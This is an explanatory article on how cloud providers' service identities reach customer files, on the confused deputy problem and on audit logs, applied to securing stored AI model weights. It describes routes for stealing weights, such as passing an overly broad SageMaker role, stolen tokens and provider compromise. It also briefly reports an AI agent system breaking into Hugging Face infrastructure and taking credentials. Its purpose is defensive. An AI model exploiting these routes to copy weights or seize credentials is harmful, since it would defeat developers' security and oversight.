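# Cloud service identities, the confused deputy problem and the audit trail of stored model weights

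## Stored model weights, cloud identities and audit logs

Companies that rent computing from a cloud provider, such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud or Microsoft Azure, keep their files on the provider's machines and let the provider's own programs work on those files. A backup program copies them, a security scanner opens them, and a training program loads them. Each program runs under a service identity, which is any identity a cloud provider's own service uses to act on a customer's resources. A single backup service may be able to read files for thousands of customers, and an attacker who cannot read a file directly may get the service to read it instead. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. Providers also keep audit logs, which customers can consult to see who did what and when.

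For AI developers that use cloud services, the files that most need protection are the ones that hold their trained models. When a service identity reads one of these files, the read is nearly always routine. If it isn't, the developer will want to know who caused it, and the developer's own logs may be the only evidence available.

### Model weights as files

A stored language model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training adjusts these numbers, and a computer combines them with a user's input to produce the output. The software that does this is comparatively ordinary, and engineers publish versions of it openly. Someone who copies the weights and has enough suitable chips can therefore run the model without the training data and without paying for training, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars for leading models, according to the *International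 AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). RAND, an American research organization, wrote in a 2024 report on weight security that a thief would gain "direct access to the crown jewels" of a developer's work.

Stealing model weights by copying them leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice the theft. The developer also cannot recall or correct the stolen copy. A thief can retrain it until it no longer refuses harmful requests. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, thieves also lack the legal, commercial and reputational reasons for caution that developers have.

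Model weights are a discrete digital artifact that a company can keep on a few secured servers, which helps the defender. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, contrast them with the know-how behind a model, which is spread over code, documents, conversations and people's memories. A company knows how many weight files it has and can, in principle, record every read of them.

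As of December 2025, there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights, according to the safety report. A later case comes closer. Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for other businesses, found on October 6, 2026 that someone was misusing its internal credentials. In its first bulletin, the company reported no evidence of access to customers' models. In its November 9 update, it reported that the intruder had reached secrets, datasets and incomplete model weights for a limited set of accounts (David, 2026, *Fireworks AI Breach*). Because the weights were incomplete, it is unclear whether anyone obtained a working model. The company took about a month to establish that the intruder had reached any weights.

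Suppose a developer has a model of one trillion parameters, a size that published models have already reached, and stores each parameter in 2 bytes. The model then takes up 2 terabytes (TB). Programs that save large models usually split them into numbered files with a maximum size. *Source code for onnx_safetensors._safetensors_io*, a library for writing such files, gives 5 gigabytes (GB) as an example maximum. At 5 GB per file, the model takes up 400 files of 2.5 billion parameters each. The developer keeps all 400 in one bucket, the cloud term for a named container of stored files.

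A common format for these files is safetensors, from Hugging Face, a company that hosts models for download. Each file starts with 8 bytes that give the length of a header. The header is readable text that describes the blocks of numbers stored after it, so a few kilobytes from each file are enough to learn much about how the model is laid out. Hugging Face's *Safetensors documentation* also shows how to load only part of a block, which is useful when several chips share a model. As a result, one file can account for many read requests in the logs. A full copy of the example model takes at least 400 requests, and possibly many thousands.

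The size of model weights helps the defender somewhat. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) counts it among the defender's main advantages when an attacker controls the server that runs the model and has to get the weights out. At 10 gigabits per second, transferring 2 TB takes about 27 minutes, long enough for someone watching outgoing traffic to notice. The advantage shrinks when one of the cloud's own services reads the weights. A copy between buckets in the same cloud never crosses the developer's network, so the developer has no traffic of its own to watch.

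### How a cloud decides who may read a file

An identity is a name that the cloud can verify. It may belong to a person, a program the customer wrote or a service the provider runs. A permission allows an identity to do a particular kind of thing, such as read the files in a bucket. Administrators mostly grant identities permissions in groups. On Google Cloud and Azure, a named group of permissions is called a role, but on AWS a role is itself an identity with permissions attached, which a person or a service can take on for a limited time.

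Permissions can also be set in a resource policy, which is attached to a resource, such as a bucket, and states who may use it. The developer in the example might attach one that allows access by its own engineers and the provider's backup service. Within a single AWS account, a grant in either the identity's policy or the resource's policy is normally enough, but an explicit denial in either overrides any grant. Anyone checking which identities can reach the 400 files therefore has to look at both.

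Once the cloud has verified an identity, it issues an access token, a string of characters that accompanies each later request and expires, often within hours. AWS issues a set of temporary keys for the same purpose. The storage system checks that the token is genuine and still valid. It generally cannot check whether the program presenting the token is the one that received it, so a thief can use a stolen token until it expires, unless another rule restricts where it can be used.

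Encryption at rest means that the provider scrambles files before writing them to disk and unscrambles them for authorized readers. It protects the weights if someone steals the disk, but does little against a service that has permission to read the files and use the key, because that service receives the decrypted weights. It also does little to protect weights loaded on a running machine. Confidential computing attracts so much interest because it uses special hardware to shield data during processing. The industry, government and academic experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among the areas of AI security they considered.

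### Why the provider's services read the files at all

A developer that barred every service identity from the bucket would lose most of what it pays the cloud provider for. In a managed service, the customer gives an instruction and the provider does the work on its own machines. A training service has to load the last saved weights to resume a run, a deployment service copies them into the memory of the chips that will run the model for users, a backup service duplicates them, and a scanner opens them to look for malicious code. These services need standing access of their own because the engineer who gave the instruction may have logged off hours before the job begins, and routing 2 TB through that engineer's laptop would be impractical.

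According to Google Cloud's documentation, some services need access to customers' resources to act on their behalf, so Google creates and manages accounts for these services, called service agents. These accounts are outside the customer's project, and the customer cannot access them directly. In AWS, policies grant access to a service by naming it as a service principal. A customer can often see which roles either kind of identity holds and withdraw them, at the risk of breaking the service. The customer learns what the identity is doing at a given moment, inside a machine the provider runs, mainly from logs.

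When an AI developer stores model weights in the cloud, it is the customer, although it is used to thinking of itself as a provider that monitors its own users' requests. It writes the policies on its bucket, and the cloud provider enforces them, runs the services that they allow to access the bucket and writes the audit log.

### Logs of settings and logs of reads

Cloud providers keep two kinds of log, and people who confuse them can easily end up with no evidence. A log of settings changes records actions such as creating a bucket, changing its policy or giving someone a new role. A data-access log records reads and writes of the stored content.

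AWS logs settings changes by default, but not reads and writes of individual files. *WKLD.07*, a page of AWS security guidance, warns of this gap and advises customers to turn on data-access logging for any bucket with sensitive contents. AWS calls the entries in that log data events and charges extra for them. According to AWS's *Amazon S3 CloudTrail events*, they are also missing from the event history, the list of recent activity that AWS shows every customer. A developer that kept the default settings would have a record of an intruder changing the bucket's policy, but not of any file reads that followed.

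Volume is the usual argument against switching this logging on, but it is a weaker argument for a bucket that holds only weights, because the files are few and large. A deployment can still generate many entries. If 1,000 servers each load the full model, the log gains at least 400,000 entries, and the 400 entries from a thief's download would be 0.1% of that.

### What it takes to attribute a read

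Attribution means working out who was behind an action. For a read by a service identity it comes down to four questions:

1. Is there a record of the read where the customer can see it?
2. Which service made the read?
3. For which resource and account did the service make it?
4. Which person or program started it?

Here is an invented log line, simpler than anything a real provider writes, for one of the 400 files:

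```
2026-11-03 02:14:07  READ  weights-bucket/model-00217-of-00400  caller=backup.cloud.example  OK
```

The line in the developer's log shows that the provider's backup service read the file, but not which customer's backup plan the service was working for. The file is easy to mistake for the resource on whose behalf the service acted, but that resource is the backup plan. The same line would appear whether the developer's own nightly plan was running or a stranger had set up a plan in another account and pointed it at the developer's bucket, which the service had permission to read.

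Even if the developer later learns that the plan was its own, it still does not know whether a schedule, an engineer or somebody using an engineer's stolen password started the job at 2:14 in the morning. Google Cloud notes in its documentation that a service agent's audit logs can leave it unclear who the agent was acting for and why. Some of its agents now add details to the logs about the person who created the job.

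### Three ways a read can be wrongful

A service identity may read weights it should not have read because somebody tricked the service, which is known as the confused deputy problem. The service runs as its engineers built it and nobody has stolen anything from it. The attacker needs only an ordinary way of giving it instructions. The defence is to make access depend on whom the service is acting for, so that the backup service can read the bucket only when carrying out the developer's plans. The caller's name in the log is correct but of little use, because the attacker appears, if at all, only as the party that made the request to the service.

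A different failure occurs when code running inside the service steals the service's credentials. Managed training and deployment services routinely run customers' code, and some older model formats, such as Python's pickle, can execute code when a program opens the file. Such code may be able to find the access token on the machine and send it elsewhere. A rule about whom the service acts for may not help, because the cloud issued the token for a legitimate job. Narrow permissions, short-lived tokens and limits on the networks from which a token works help more. The log again shows the service's name, although the service never made the request. The best clue may be an unfamiliar network address, if the log includes addresses.

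Recent intrusions show that attackers value such credentials, although the published accounts concern companies that host models or run them for others, not the large clouds. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that in July 2026 an AI agent system broke into part of the company's infrastructure and gained access to several credentials used by its services. In the Fireworks case, the attacker used the vendor's valid credentials on October 7 to read driver's license data in a cloud environment that Uber had built for Fireworks to work in. By Uber's account, which David summarizes, no alert fired. Uber cut the connection on October 9, after Fireworks had notified it.

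The remaining possibility is that the provider itself is at fault, because an intruder controls its systems or an employee abuses them. Fireworks also experienced a version of this, as a customer. According to Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, on October 23 criminals attacked an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines, and the next day they went through that provider to reach the machines and run their own program. Bucket policies are weak protection in such a case because the provider enforces them. The log is weak evidence because the provider writes it, and a sufficiently powerful intruder might read the files without producing an entry. A developer that wants protection against its own provider has to withhold something from it, such as the encryption key. Even then, a service that runs the model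 must at some point hold the weights in usable form.

Whether developers should plan for this is disputed. In May 2025 Anthropic amended its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules on which safeguards its models require, so that its ASL-3 security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders or insiders whom a state has compromised. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that "insiders" here means people who work at Anthropic, and that it would be unreasonable to extend the word to staff at Amazon or Google. On that reading, the exclusion does not cover a cloud employee who can reach the weights, so Anthropic has promised to defend against a person whose actions its own logs may never show.

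## The identities cloud services use to reach customer files

A cloud service can read model weights only if the storage system recognizes the service's identity and has a rule that allows the read. Providers differ in who creates the identity, where the permission is recorded, who holds the credentials, which policy the storage system checks when the service reads a file, and whether the customer can remove the access. A developer needs to know these details to work out which services can open its files and how to stop them.

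AWS's *CloudTrail userIdentity element*, a guide to the part of a log entry that identifies the caller, lists four forms of service identity: service principals, service roles, service-linked roles and forward access sessions.

### An AWS service named in a bucket's policy

The simplest form needs only a statement in the bucket's resource policy. Suppose the developer in the example decides to give away its model and wants the public to download it through CloudFront, AWS's service for delivering files quickly around the world. It adds this statement:

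```
"Effect": "Allow",
"Principal": { "Service": "cloudfront.amazonaws.com" },
"Action": "s3:GetObject",
"Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::weights-bucket/*"
```

`cloudfront.amazonaws.com` is CloudFront's service principal. `s3:GetObject` is the permission to read a file in S3, AWS's file storage, and the asterisk covers every file in the bucket. According to AWS, each service defines its own name, and a policy cannot use an asterisk in place of the name to allow all services.

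The developer creates only the policy statement. CloudFront's credentials stay inside AWS. When CloudFront requests a file, S3 checks the bucket's policy, finds CloudFront named there and returns the file. The permissions of the developer's own users and roles don't affect the request, because CloudFront is not one of them. Deleting the statement ends the access.

Every customer that uses CloudFront writes the same name in its policy. Service names vary by region only for some requests from AWS regions that customers must opt in to. When a service in one of these regions sends a request to another region, it uses a longer name, such as `s3.ap-east-1.amazonaws.com`, and a policy with only the ordinary name does not allow the request. The longer name shows which region the request came from, but not which customer the service is working for. To restrict access by customer, the developer has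 to add a source condition, which the statement above lacks. This condition admits a service only when it acts for a named resource, account or organization.

### Service roles

The AWS services that load models instead use a service role, which is a role in the customer's own account that the customer allows a service to take on. Its trust policy lists who may take on the role, including the service principal. Its permissions policy lists what the role may do, such as read files in a certain bucket.

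When a service takes on the role, AWS issues it temporary credentials, and S3 then treats the service as that role. S3 checks the role's permissions policy and the bucket's policy, as it would if one of the developer's engineers were using the role. One trust policy can name several services, and each of them gets everything the permissions policy allows.

The customer creates the role and can edit or delete it. When an administrator saves a policy that names a role as a principal, AWS stores the role's unique ID in place of its name. If an intruder deletes the role and creates another with the same name, the new role has a different ID and the policy does not grant it access. Some administrators instead identify the role in a condition, using the key `aws:PrincipalArn`. AWS does not convert names to IDs in conditions, so any new role with the old name gets the permission.

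### Loading the 400 files into SageMaker

Amazon SageMaker is AWS's managed service for training and running models. To run the example model on it, the developer goes through four steps:

1. An administrator creates an execution role, SageMaker's term for the service role it uses. The trust policy names `sagemaker.amazonaws.com`, and the permissions policy allows `s3:GetObject` on the weights.
2. An engineer uploads the 400 files under a common prefix, the opening part of a file's name, which works much like a folder.
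3. The engineer sends SageMaker a request called CreateModel, which gives the prefix, the role and the software that will run the model.
4. The engineer creates an endpoint, the address where the running model accepts requests. SageMaker starts the machines, takes on the role and downloads the files to a folder on them.

The prefix is there because the model is large. According to AWS's *Deploying uncompressed models*, packing the files into one compressed archive works well for small models, but unpacking hundreds of billions of parameters on an endpoint can take a long time. AWS therefore recommends leaving large models uncompressed, and SageMaker downloads every file under the prefix.

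The deployment thus uses a service role. AWS's *CreateModel*, the reference page for the request in step 3, describes it as a role that SageMaker can assume to reach the model artifacts, which include the weights. For models packed into a single archive, AWS says the Security Token Service issues the temporary credentials for the download. Roles generally get their credentials from this service, so downloading the 400 separate files presumably works the same way.

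The engineer in step 3 needs no permission to read the weights, but does need `iam:PassRole`, which allows a person or program to hand a role to a service. This permission is easy to grant too broadly. One of the sample policies in AWS's *How to use SageMaker AI execution roles*, meant for notebooks in which engineers write and run code, allows the holder to pass any role to SageMaker. Someone with that policy who cannot open the weights could choose a role that can, supply their own software in the CreateModel request and have SageMaker load the files into it. A list of everyone with permission to read the bucket would not include this person. AWS also shows how to restrict the roles' access to particular files, but this does not limit which roles the holder can pass.

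The bucket's name can affect which files the role can open. The AWS console automatically attaches a ready-made permissions policy, `AmazonSageMakerFullAccess`, to new execution roles. The policy lets a role read and write files where the name of the bucket or file contains "sagemaker" (in any of three capitalizations) or "aws-glue". It also lets the role list the contents of any bucket. A role with only this policy could see the names of the 400 files in `weights-bucket` but could not open them. If the developer had named the bucket `sagemaker-weights`, every role with the policy could read the model, including roles that engineers had created for unrelated experiments.

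The software that runs the model also uses the role. A developer might add permissions to the role so that this software can fetch a configuration file, and the software can also use the role's permission to read the weights. Malicious code planted in one of the software's libraries may be able to read them too. The CreateModel request has an optional setting, `EnableNetworkIsolation`, that blocks network calls to and from the container, the package in which the software runs. If the software does not need the network, this setting can remove the obvious way of sending data out.

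Amazon Bedrock, which runs models without the customer having to manage servers, can also import a customer's own weights. According to AWS's *Use Custom model import to import a customized open-source model*, text models must be smaller than 200 GB, and models that also handle other kinds of data, such as images, must be smaller than 100 GB. The example model is 2 TB, ten times the higher limit, so it can't be imported. A text model with 80 billion parameters would take up 160 GB, or 32 files of 5 GB each, and could qualify if Bedrock supports its design.

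Bedrock's import also uses a service role. AWS's *Submit a model import job* says the customer can choose an existing role or have the console create one. AWS's *Create a service role for importing pre-trained models* gives the role's two policies. The trust policy names `bedrock.amazonaws.com` and can include a source condition that limits the role to import jobs in the customer's account. SageMaker's standard trust policy has no such condition. The permissions policy allows Bedrock to list and read the files in one bucket, on the condition that the bucket belongs to a specified account. If the weights are in a different account, the customer has to enter that account's number.

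### Service-linked roles

A service-linked role also appears in the customer's account, but the service owns it. AWS's *Create a service-linked role* explains that the service defines both of the role's policies. The customer's administrators can view the permissions but cannot edit them. Unless the service specifies otherwise, no other service can take on the role.

Some services create the role automatically when a customer first uses them, so administrators may find roles they never made. They can delete a role only after deleting the resources that depend on it. AWS says this protects against accidentally cutting off a service still in use, but it also prevents an administrator who distrusts the role from removing it immediately. Explicitly denying the role access in the bucket's policy is a quicker way to keep it away from the weights, though this may break whatever the service was doing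 there.

AWS also warns that these roles can give people indirect access. In its example, creating a database in RDS, a managed database service, also creates a service-linked role if there isn't one already. RDS uses that role to call several other AWS services, so a user who is allowed to create databases can reach those services through RDS, possibly without permission to use them directly. For a bucket of weights, an administrator would have to check whether any service-linked role can read it and then who is allowed to give that service instructions. The same check makes sense for ordinary service roles, but the administrator can narrow those roles' permissions if the check finds a problem.

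### Forward access sessions

In a forward access session, a service uses its caller's permissions and has no standing permission from the customer. AWS's *Forward access sessions* (2025) gives the example of a file encrypted with a key in AWS Key Management Service (KMS), which stores encryption keys and controls their use. A role named `data-reader` requests the file from S3. S3 checks that `data-reader` may read it, then sends KMS a decryption request that includes the role's identity. KMS checks that `data-reader` may use the key. If either check fails, the read fails.

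This also happens during the SageMaker deployment if the developer has encrypted the weights with such a key. SageMaker uses the service role to read each file, and S3 then uses a forward access session to request decryption under the same role. The role therefore needs permission to read the files and to use the key, and the developer can stop further downloads by withdrawing either permission.

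Because the second service checks the original caller's permissions, an attacker generally gains little by sending a request through the first service. Network restrictions complicate this, because many companies deny any request to a sensitive bucket from outside their private network. A forward access session does not carry over the private-network details of the original request, so the rule blocks it too. AWS tells customers to write an exception, either for all forward access sessions or for those from particular services.

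An exception could help a thief who has stolen an engineer's credentials and is working from outside the network. A direct request to the bucket would fail, but the thief could use one of the excepted services to read the files. AWS's sample policy prevents this by also applying the network rule to the caller's request to the service. In the sample, Athena, which runs queries on stored files, may read from S3 on the caller's behalf, but the caller must contact Athena from the private network.

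A service can open a forward access session only after somebody has made a request that requires one. Such a session suits a read that happens while the caller waits, but the service needs a role for a job that runs after the caller has logged off.

### Google's service agents

A project is Google Cloud's basic container for resources, and projects can sit inside folders, which sit inside an organization. Service agents exist outside the customer's projects, so they don't appear in a project's list of service accounts. Google Cloud also hides them on the page that shows who has which role, unless an administrator ticks a box labelled "Include Google-provided role grants".

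According to Google Cloud, each service agent belongs to a particular resource, usually a project, folder or organization, and acts only for that resource and whatever is inside it. Some belong to something smaller, such as a single database. The agent's address, which looks like an email address, shows what it belongs to. Google Cloud's *Service agents* gives these patterns, among many others:

```
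service-PROJECT_NUMBER@gcp-sa-aiplatform.iam.gserviceaccount.com
service-folder-FOLDER_NUMBER@gcp-sa-audit-manager.iam.gserviceaccount.com
service-org-ORGANIZATION_NUMBER@gcp-sa-cloudkms.iam.gserviceaccount.com
bqcx-PROJECT_NUMBER-IDENTIFIER@gcp-sa-bigquery-condel.iam.gserviceaccount.com
```

The first three belong to a project, a folder and an organization. The last belongs to one connection between Google's BigQuery database service and another data source, and the identifier distinguishes it from other connections in the same project. Google warns that the format may change, so developers who base alerts on these addresses have to keep the alerts up to date.

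Google usually creates an agent when the customer first uses the service, and many agents that belong to a project receive their roles automatically. Another Google account, `service-agent-manager@system.gserviceaccount.com`, adds these roles to the project's allow policy, Google's term for the list of who has which role. This account is visible only in audit logs, where its changes are a normal part of setting up a new service. An administrator who sees them may suspect an intruder, since an unfamiliar account has just changed who can access the project.

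A role granted on a project applies to every bucket in the project, unless a condition or a deny rule limits it. An agent can therefore have access to the weights even if it is not listed in the bucket's policy. A careful developer could keep the weights in one project, run the AI services in another, and grant the second project's agents access only to the bucket that holds the weights. The developer can also ask Google to create a service's agent before using the service. Google does not automatically grant roles to agents created this way, so the developer has to choose them, and the service may not work properly if some are left out.

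A customer can write a deny rule that covers all identities, but Google recommends exempting the customer's service agents so that Google's services keep working. If a developer follows this advice, its rule blocks everyone except the service agents from reading the weights, and the agents' access then depends on their roles.

The Google APIs Service Agent is an older identity that runs internal processes for the customer, mainly for Compute Engine, Google's service for renting virtual machines. Its address ends in `@cloudservices.gserviceaccount.com`. In projects created before April 2026, it may automatically have the Editor role, which Google describes as "highly permissive". In newer projects, it normally gets a much narrower role for managing groups of machines, but it can still get Editor if the customer turns on Cloud Deployment Manager, a tool for setting up resources from a template.

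The Editor role does not itself include permission to read stored files, but Google Cloud has by default given a project's editors that access through the policy of each new bucket. If nobody has removed that entry, an agent with the Editor role can read any weights in the bucket. Google recommends checking whether the agent can work with fewer permissions than Editor gives. A developer who stores weights in the project should also check the bucket's policy.

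### The agents of Vertex AI

Vertex AI is Google's counterpart to SageMaker. Google now calls it Agent Platform in its documentation, for example in Google Cloud's *Agent Platform access control with IAM*, but many of the agents and roles still have the old name. Google lists at least nine agents for the service. Three of them get no role on the project automatically, and the other six share four roles:

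- The Vertex AI Service Agent role goes to three agents, including the main one, which carries out the service's own features.
- The Vertex AI Custom Code Service Agent role goes to the agent that customers' own training code uses.
- The Vertex AI Rapid Eval Service Agent role goes to an agent for evaluating models.
- The Vertex AI Reasoning Engine Service Agent role goes to an agent for Reasoning Engine, which hosts AI agents that customers build.

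Google Cloud's *使用 IAM 进行 Vertex AI 访问权限控制*, an older Chinese-language guide to access control in Vertex AI, states in general terms that the agents' permissions may include read-only access to all Cloud Storage resources and BigQuery data in the project. A developer on Google Cloud would keep its model weights in Cloud Storage. The guide also lists a tenth agent, the Vertex AI RAG Data Service Agent, which reads data that users have imported for a model to consult.

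An agent without a role has no such access. To check whether a particular agent can read files, an administrator can look in its role for `storage.objects.get`, Google's equivalent of `s3:GetObject`. The custom code agent deserves the closest look because it works for code that the customer's engineers wrote or downloaded. That code may be able to use all of the agent's access, even if the training job needs only one folder of data. According to the same guide, customers can instead run the code under a service account that they create and give only the permissions the job needs.

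### Azure's managed identities and first-party applications

On Azure, a customer's resource, such as a virtual machine or an endpoint that runs a model, can have a managed identity. The customer can turn on an identity for one resource, in which case Azure deletes it along with the resource, or create one separately and attach it to several. Azure generates and replaces the credentials, so the customer doesn't have to store a password. Code on the machine requests an access token from a local address and presents it to the storage system.

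To let the identity read weights, an administrator assigns it a role such as Storage Blob Data Reader. The assignment can cover one container (Azure's word for a bucket), a storage account (which holds many containers), or a whole subscription (Azure's unit of billing and administration), including every storage account in it. Azure checks these assignments at each read, and the customer can withdraw them. Like an AWS service role, a managed identity is only as safe as the machine that uses it, because any code that can reach the local address can request a token.

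Microsoft's own services may instead use first-party applications. Microsoft registers each application once, in its own directory of identities, and holds the credentials. When a customer starts using a service, an entry for the application usually appears in the customer's directory. Microsoft calls this entry a service principal, although the term means something else on AWS. The application's ID is the same for all customers, but the entry has a different ID in each directory.

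A customer can assign storage roles to the entry and remove them, but has less control over the application itself. Microsoft may have authorized the application in advance for certain operations. Deleting the entry can break the service, and Azure may recreate the entry when the service next needs it.

A customer can set a storage account's firewall to accept requests only from chosen networks. Azure's "trusted services" exception lets through some Microsoft services whose addresses the customer cannot put on that list. The exception covers only network access, so these services must still prove their identity and have authorization for what they do. For many services, the particular resource, such as a machine-learning workspace, needs a managed identity with a suitable role. Others may carry out a fixed set of operations, such as backups, because the customer has registered the service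 in its subscription. A customer that finds the exception too broad can admit individual resources by name instead.

Programs can also read from Azure storage without using an identity. Each storage account has two keys, and a program with either key can read everything in the account. Some services store a key and use it to read files, so checking which identities have roles will not reveal these services. A developer that wants every read to come from an identity it can name has to turn off access by key.

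### One shared name or a separate agent for each project

When an AWS service reads the bucket directly under its service principal, S3 cannot distinguish a stranger's job from the developer's own, and it allows both unless the developer has added a source condition. On Google Cloud, a stranger's job would use an agent with the stranger's project number in its address. The developer has given that agent no role, so Cloud Storage refuses the request even if the developer has written no condition.

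The protection is weaker inside a project. Engineers who may submit jobs to Vertex AI share the project's agents, so a new employee's job can reach storage under the same identity as an administrator's. A developer on AWS can separate the two by creating a service role for each job, and a developer on Google Cloud can do much the same for custom code by using separate service accounts. Somebody has to maintain the extra identities, though, and people in a busy research team will be tempted to reuse one that already works.

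On Azure, each managed identity belongs to one customer and often to a single resource. A first-party application has the same ID for every customer, as an AWS service has the same name, but each customer's directory has its own entry for the application, with its own role assignments.

| Form | Who creates it | Where the permission sits | Who holds the credentials | What the cloud checks at the read | Can the customer remove the access? |
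|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS service principal in a resource policy | AWS | The bucket's policy | AWS | The bucket's policy | Yes, by deleting the statement |
| AWS service role | The customer, sometimes through a service's console | The role's permissions policy; the trust policy admits the service | The service, temporarily | The role's permissions and the bucket's policy | Yes, by editing or deleting the role |
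| AWS service-linked role | The service, or the customer from the service's template | Policies that the service defines | The service, temporarily | The role's permissions and the bucket's policy | Partly: deletion requires removing dependent resources first, but the bucket's policy can deny access |
| AWS forward access session | The service, after a caller's request | The caller's existing permissions | The service, for that request | The caller's permissions, at each service | Yes, by reducing the caller's permissions or denying requests through the service |
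| Google service agent | Google | Allow policies on the bucket, project, folder or organization | Google | Those allow policies and any deny rules | Yes, by withdrawing roles, though the agent itself remains |
| Azure managed identity | Azure, at the customer's request | Role assignments on the storage or a level above it | Azure, which issues tokens to the resource | The role assignments | Yes, by withdrawing the role or deleting the identity |
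| Microsoft first-party application | Microsoft | Role assignments, or authorization that Microsoft sets in advance | Microsoft | The role assignments or advance authorization | Partly: the customer can withdraw roles it assigned |

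## The confused deputy problem and the conditions that prevent it

Programmers ran into this problem decades before cloud storage existed, on a shared computer where it put a company's billing records at risk. The cloud version has the same structure, so the original case makes the defences that AWS, Google and Microsoft offer easier to understand.

### The compiler that overwrote the billing file

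The name comes from a story Norm Hardy told in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). The events took place about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Hardy calls the story "nearly true" because he changed some inessential details.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler stored in a system directory called SYSX, and they could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on which language features people used and wrote them to a file in SYSX called STAT. To allow this, Tymshare's staff gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to files in its own directory.

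SYSX also held BILL, the billing information file. A user learned its name and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. When the compiler tried to open BILL for writing, the operating system allowed it because the compiler had the license. The debugging output then replaced the billing records.

Neither permission was clearly wrong. Users had good reasons to choose where their output went, and the compiler needed to write in SYSX. Hardy considers the obvious repairs and rejects them. If the compiler refused names in other directories, it would block useful requests. It could refuse only names in SYSX, but that directory didn't have its name yet when the programmers wrote the code, and some users might have legitimate access to it. A check for BILL alone would leave other sensitive files exposed, and programmers would have to change the compiler for each new one.

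A narrower license, for STAT only, would have protected the billing data, but a user could still have named STAT as the debugging file and destroyed the statistics. According to Hardy, the underlying problem is that the compiler has authority from two sources, its license and the user who runs it, and cannot specify which one to use when it opens a file. Tymshare added a way for programs to choose between the two. But some programs needed more than two, and there were kinds of authority other than access to files.

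### A definition, and a limit on permission checks

Gallo (2026), in *Proof-of-Continuity*, a paper on how authority passes from one program to the next, defines the problem formally. A privilege is a pair (o, r), where o is an operation, such as reading, and r is a resource, such as a file. There is a confused deputy if a user U, a deputy D and a privilege (o, r) meet four conditions:

1. U does not have (o, r).
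2. D has (o, r).
3. U sends D a request.
4. As a consequence of the request, D performs o on r.

In Hardy's story, o is writing and r is BILL. For the example model, o is reading, r is one of the 400 files and D is a cloud service.

Taken literally, these conditions also cover actions a company wants. An engineer who has no permission to read the weights may still have the job of deploying the model, and SageMaker then reads the files because of the engineer's request. Gallo therefore refines the definition so that it depends on whether the requester had the right to cause the action, which may be broader than the right to perform it directly. For example, a payment gateway properly moves money through bank systems that its customers cannot use themselves. For the weights, someone at the developer has to decide who may cause a read. On AWS, `iam:PassRole` is one place to record that decision,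 but an administrator who grants it for every role has not really decided who may cause a read.

Gallo also proves a simple result about permission checks. Suppose the compiler writes to STAT twice, once to record its statistics and once because a user gave STAT as the name of the debugging file. The program, the operation and the file are the same both times, so a check that considers only whether the compiler holds the privilege must give the same answer. Any rule that allows one write and refuses the other has to use some information about what led to the request. This gives a useful test for a cloud provider's defences, because any defence that works must supply that information.

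### Authority that comes with the name

Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that identifies an object and authorizes its holder to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for STAT and use it only for statistics. The user would supply a capability for the debugging file. A user without permission to write to BILL would have no capability for it, so the attack would fail without any check on file names. Hardy had a professional interest in this conclusion, since his company, Key Logic, had developed an operating system based on capabilities.

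S3's presigned links work similarly. Each link lets whoever holds it read one file until the link expires. A service that receives these links from its users needs no permission of its own on the bucket, and an attacker who can't read the weights can't make a link that works. However, anyone who copies a valid link can use it.

*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003), the best-known case for capabilities, argues that access lists and capabilities behave differently once programs start making requests. Many security researchers had thought of them as two ways of writing down the same table of who may use what. With an access list, the resource has a list of permitted users, and programs refer to the resource by a name that carries no authority. One party can then supply the name while another supplies the authority, as happened with BILL. The paper calls the property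 that prevents this "no designation without authority", and argues that no access-list system can have it.

Miller and colleagues also want programs to select the authority they use, and compare the alternative to a door that opens automatically for anyone who is authorized. A bucket policy works much like this door, because S3 checks which service is requesting a file. Requiring a key helps, but a deputy that tries every key it has until one fits can still open the wrong door for the wrong person. Miller and colleagues conclude that if names and authority are inseparable, an attacker can no longer succeed just by naming a resource that is off limits.

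In 2016, Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, worked out how far this protection goes. They designed a small programming language in which each piece of code runs with a certain level of authority and each memory location has an owner. In their definition, a program is free of confused deputy attacks if at least one of these statements is true of every location the attacker wants to change:

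- The attacker's choice of code makes no difference to the location's final value.
- The attacker could have written that final value there directly.

Capabilities prevent the attack on the compiler because the attacker never obtains a reference to BILL and so cannot pass one on. They don't help when the deputy already holds the reference for a good reason and the attacker influences what the deputy does with it. In one example, the deputy copies a value from a location the attacker can write to into one the attacker can't, much as a web server might pass a visitor's malicious text into a database. In another, the attacker controls only a true-or-false value, and the deputy writes 41 or 42 depending on it.

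Capabilities prevent every attack in the language if trusted code never starts with a reference to anything the attacker wants to change. Rajani and colleagues concede that this restriction makes the language useless for almost all practical purposes. Hardy's compiler would break the rule because it has to hold a reference to STAT.

They prove that tracking the origin of data can prevent all the attacks without that restriction. The system labels every value with the least trusted source that influenced it, including through branches in the program, and refuses to write a value with a low label to a protected location. These checks also stop some harmless programs. Because a user's source code legitimately affects the amount on the bill, programmers have to mark some code as exempt. The proof doesn't cover attacks through that code.

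These theorems are about overwriting data, whereas a thief of model weights wants to read it. The gap in capabilities seems to apply to reading too. Suppose a backup service holds a valid capability for each of the 400 files and looks up the destination in a settings file. An attacker who can edit the settings can redirect the copy without naming a weight file.

Gallo addresses long chains of requests. A capability ties authority to a single step, but a service that stores it might later use it for an unrelated request. Gallo proposes that every step carry evidence of the step that caused it, and no more authority than that step had. If Cᵢ is the set of privileges at step i, then Cᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Cᵢ, and the last step cannot have a privilege that was missing at the start. Gallo assumes that nobody can forge the evidence but does not specify how to produce it. AWS's forward access sessions apply a similar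 idea to some requests by having the second service check the original caller's permissions. For reads under a service principal, AWS relies on access lists with extra information about the source.

### An outside company with many customers

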